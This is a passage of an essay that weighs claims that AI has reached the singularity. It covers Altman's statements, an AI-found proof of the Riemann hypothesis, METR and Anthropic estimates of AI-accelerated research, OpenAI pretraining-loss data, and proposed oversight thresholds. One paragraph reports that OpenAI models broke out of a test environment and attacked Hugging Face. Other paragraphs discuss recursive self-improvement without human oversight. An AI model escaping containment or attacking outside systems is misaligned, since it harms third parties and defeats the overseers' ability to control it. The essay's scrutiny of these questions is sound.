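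Such a curve has no point for Altman to be "past". Fortune (2025) supplied one by reading his event horizon as the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Klainerman reads it as a point of no return, at which a system can improve itself autonomously. On that reading, Altman contradicts his opening line, because he says later in the essay that AI doesn't yet improve itself autonomously. His claim doesn't fit the physics either, since nobody can tell at the time that they have crossed an event horizon.

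### Past the horizon and on the eve

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman made the December statement on a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Altman said he thought "the SF crowd" was right that we are "on the eve of the singularity".

This is consistent with the June 2025 statement. Someone who falls into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity, so for a while they are past the horizon and on the eve of the singularity.

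Nobody inside an event horizon can turn back, but in December Altman wanted to slow down. He called for "common limits" on how fast and how far AI can improve itself. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he was not very confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong. A week earlier he and his colleague Greg Brockman had proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI can become. Such limits are futile if people can no longer stop. It seems much more likely that they still can, and that the event horizon was a poor metaphor.

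The July 2026 statement is harder to fit in. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes Altman as adding "This is the moment." If the singularity is an event, it can't be happening in July and still be a day away in December. If it's a long, gradual process, it could have started by July with the dramatic part still to come. Altman's language in December fits this reading, since he also asked how people are "supposed to live through the singularity" now that AI makes discoveries so fast.

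Hardly any evidence could count against the claim that the singularity has begun. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that on Altman's view, people could treat each new AI capability as a sign that the transformation has arrived. Economic data might not test the claim either. Altman told the podcast that AI is "massively deflationary" and that GDP may go down while people's lives get much better. An economy with falling GDP would fail Nordhaus's test of 20% growth.

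### Can anyone predict 2029?

Altman also discusses how far ahead people can predict in the December interview. In the Chinese transcript in 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately and that people in 2020 could still roughly foresee 2025, but that he now can't say anything confident about 2029.

The horizon has therefore shrunk from 20 years to 5, and then to less than about 3. A straight line through the first two figures reaches zero around the start of September 2026. If the horizon instead halves every ten years, it is about 3.1 years in December 2026 and never reaches zero. Altman's last figure is too vague to show which pattern fits better.

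The figures are also historically doubtful. Hardly anybody in 2000 foresaw smartphones, let alone a pandemic in 2020. Altman's own essay contradicts the figure for 2020, since he wrote that an accurate description of 2025 would have sounded crazy in 2020, even crazier than his predictions for 2030 sounded in 2025.

That essay also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and that happened, so at least one forecaster could predict this development a year and a half ahead.

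In 2025 Altman argued that people would adapt "if history is any guide", but by December 2026 he seems to have decided that history was no longer a reliable guide, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026). This moves him closer to Vinge, though he told the podcast that the limits on AI needn't last forever because people will get smarter too. Moravec made much the same point to Vinge in 1982.

### The proofs of November 2026

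*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026), an essay of 28 November, starts from six days of news. Bauschard argues that AI produces new knowledge and people use some of it to build better AI, and he says this loop "is what the word Singularity was always about". That isn't right, since Ulam's sentence has no such loop and Vinge thought superhuman intelligence was the essential feature. His definition is clear, though, and close to Good's intelligence explosion.

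The biggest item in Bauschard's week is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first but says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

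Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so this is excellent evidence of superhuman ability in one kind of intellectual work. It supports a narrow version of Vinge's singularity but doesn't meet Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people at everything. It also doesn't show a feedback loop, because knowing more about prime numbers doesn't help anyone train a better model.

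It is also weak evidence that machines have become incomprehensible. Nobody can read 17 million lines, but by 25 November there was a version with 76,000, which is about 1,900 pages at 40 lines to a page. Klainerman's own work on the stability of black holes is longer, at well over 2,000 pages.

Bauschard thinks the speed matters more than the proof. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a decades-old result connected with the hypothesis but had not proved the hypothesis itself. The full proof came three months later. This is a good reason to be wary of reassurances that AI has "not yet" done something, but one interval on one problem isn't enough to establish a growth rate.

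Another of the autumn's results comes closer to a self-improvement loop. In October OpenAI released a proof about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), the basic operation of modern AI. For two tables with n rows and n columns, the work grows roughly as a power of n, and the proof lowers the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. With 10,000 rows, that would cut the work to about a third if everything else stayed equal, which it usually doesn't. Earlier record-setting methods have so much overhead that they are faster only for tables too big for any computer. Unless the new method is different, AI laboratories will gain nothing from it directly.

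### How much of the research does AI do?

Better evidence for a loop comes from inside the laboratories. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models.

That is a very fast rise, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest continued at the old pace, the research would go 1.35 times as fast. People may well have handed over the easiest work first.

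According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement internally by comparing its choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Since research is largely a chain of such choices, this may matter more than how much code Claude writes.

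*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an attempt by the evaluator METR to measure the overall effect. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

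The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 if the team includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

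Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply:

1. Capabilities improve because companies use more computing power for training and because they find better methods. If only the methods have sped up, they have to supply the whole increase, so they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour has increased, the increase in labour is the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts it at 4 to 9 times.
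3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour still, maybe 10 times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The squaring makes the result very sensitive to the starting figure. With METR's 1.4 instead of 2, the first step gives about 1.6 to 1.8, and the second gives 2.6 to 3.2. That would still be a remarkable amount of help, but far less than 10.

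*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of comments that began in 2024 and now covers the METR report, offers a rival explanation for the doubling. On a standard index of capabilities, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. Nobody credits the 2024 jump to AI systems doing research, because the AI agents of the time weren't good enough.

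This is a serious objection. OpenAI has similar agents, so one would expect it to have sped up a second time if AI-led research caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR may have an answer, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't judge.

Even if METR is right, one doubling of research speed doesn't show that the feedback loop is strong enough for an intelligence explosion, only that it exists. Research could double in speed and then stay there. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't measure how strong the loop is.

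### A sevenfold break in the trend

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI data on pretraining loss that seem at first to show the missing second acceleration. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a loss of zero would mean perfect prediction.

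In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models in a test on OpenAI's own code. On these lines, the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the loss values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In the usual units, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The step from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and takes just under one at the new rate.

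This is the clearest sign of acceleration in 2026, and it supports the view that technological change is speeding up. It can't support an infinity, because a loss can't fall below zero. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in under five years, but the decline will have to slow well before then because programmers make arbitrary choices that nobody can predict. The fit also has only one bend, whereas a growing feedback loop should keep bending the line.

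The bend may have little to do with AI. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The bend would then come from clearing that backlog. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat without insisting that it is true, which seems fair. Pachocki says an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

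Two broad indexes of capability don't show the break from trend seen in the loss. In a note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, largely because of later training. So a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls doesn't mean that intelligence is growing seven times as fast.

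### Human direction and slow experiments

Some people reject the claims because humans are still in charge. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Discussing the incident, Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune that a singularity would involve AI escaping control, setting its own goals and sustaining itself. The models had crossed a boundary, he said, but they were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down.

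Klainerman makes a similar point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly changes its own code, tests the changes and can get better at making further ones. Nobody has to approve each change, but its designers chose the objectives and the tests.

Human direction rules out a singularity in Jackson's sense, but not Good's intelligence explosion, since Good wanted the machine to be docile. It is also compatible with Vinge's definition, which is about how intelligent a machine is, because a superhuman machine can still take orders.

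Klainerman also argues that AI's abilities are uneven. He thinks AI does best where people have already stated the question and developed the concepts, as with famous open problems, and that creating new concepts is a different ability. As an example, he cites the equation of degree five, which Niels Abel proved has no general solution using only arithmetic and roots. Évariste Galois then explained why by creating a theory of symmetry that changed algebra, and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof.

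Klainerman wrote in October, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof shows that AI can do what Abel did, but it doesn't refute him, because whether AI can do what Galois did is still an open question. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman predicted in July that within a few years AI would also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible. He also expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will still make the major improvements in AI that require new ideas, but the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes that look optimistic.

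Computing power and the need for experiments also limit the pace of progress. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, ten times as much labour makes the search for better methods only about 3.2 times as fast. In Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, as described by The Decoder, computing power still limits the pace. Delays are longer outside computing. Altman expects big advances in biology and medicine next, but admits that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed them up, because experiments are slow and data is limited.

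### Thresholds that could replace the word

Several people have proposed thresholds that are easier to check than a singularity. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 has one for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when its capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly be due to AI, not just to more computing power.

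This compares one company's current speed with its past speed. It doesn't measure any system's intelligence, and it would be just as true of steady doubling as of runaway growth.

It has already proved hard to apply. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company added that the speedup might plausibly exceed that factor. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration,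 while Cotra thought it already had. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, so all of these assessments could be right.

Pachocki prefers pretraining loss, a single number that a company can calculate exactly. He proposes that companies agree on a series of limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, because he wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect later stages of training. Companies could stay within a limit on loss and put more effort into those stages.

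Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses full recursive self-improvement as the threshold. He says a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong, or companies could hit a bottleneck or choose to stop. This threshold depends on who does the research, so it comes closest to Good's argument, but unlike loss, it has no agreed measure.

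Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines "Minimal AGI" as a system that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). This definition requires breadth at an ordinary human level, so a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis can still fall short if it is bad at something most people find easy.

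Legg's estimate implies a 35% chance that no AI will reach minimal AGI before 2028. Minimal AGI is a much lower standard than superhuman intelligence in all areas, so anyone who accepts that estimate can't be confident that AI had surpassed human intelligence in general by July 2026, when Musk said we were in the singularity.
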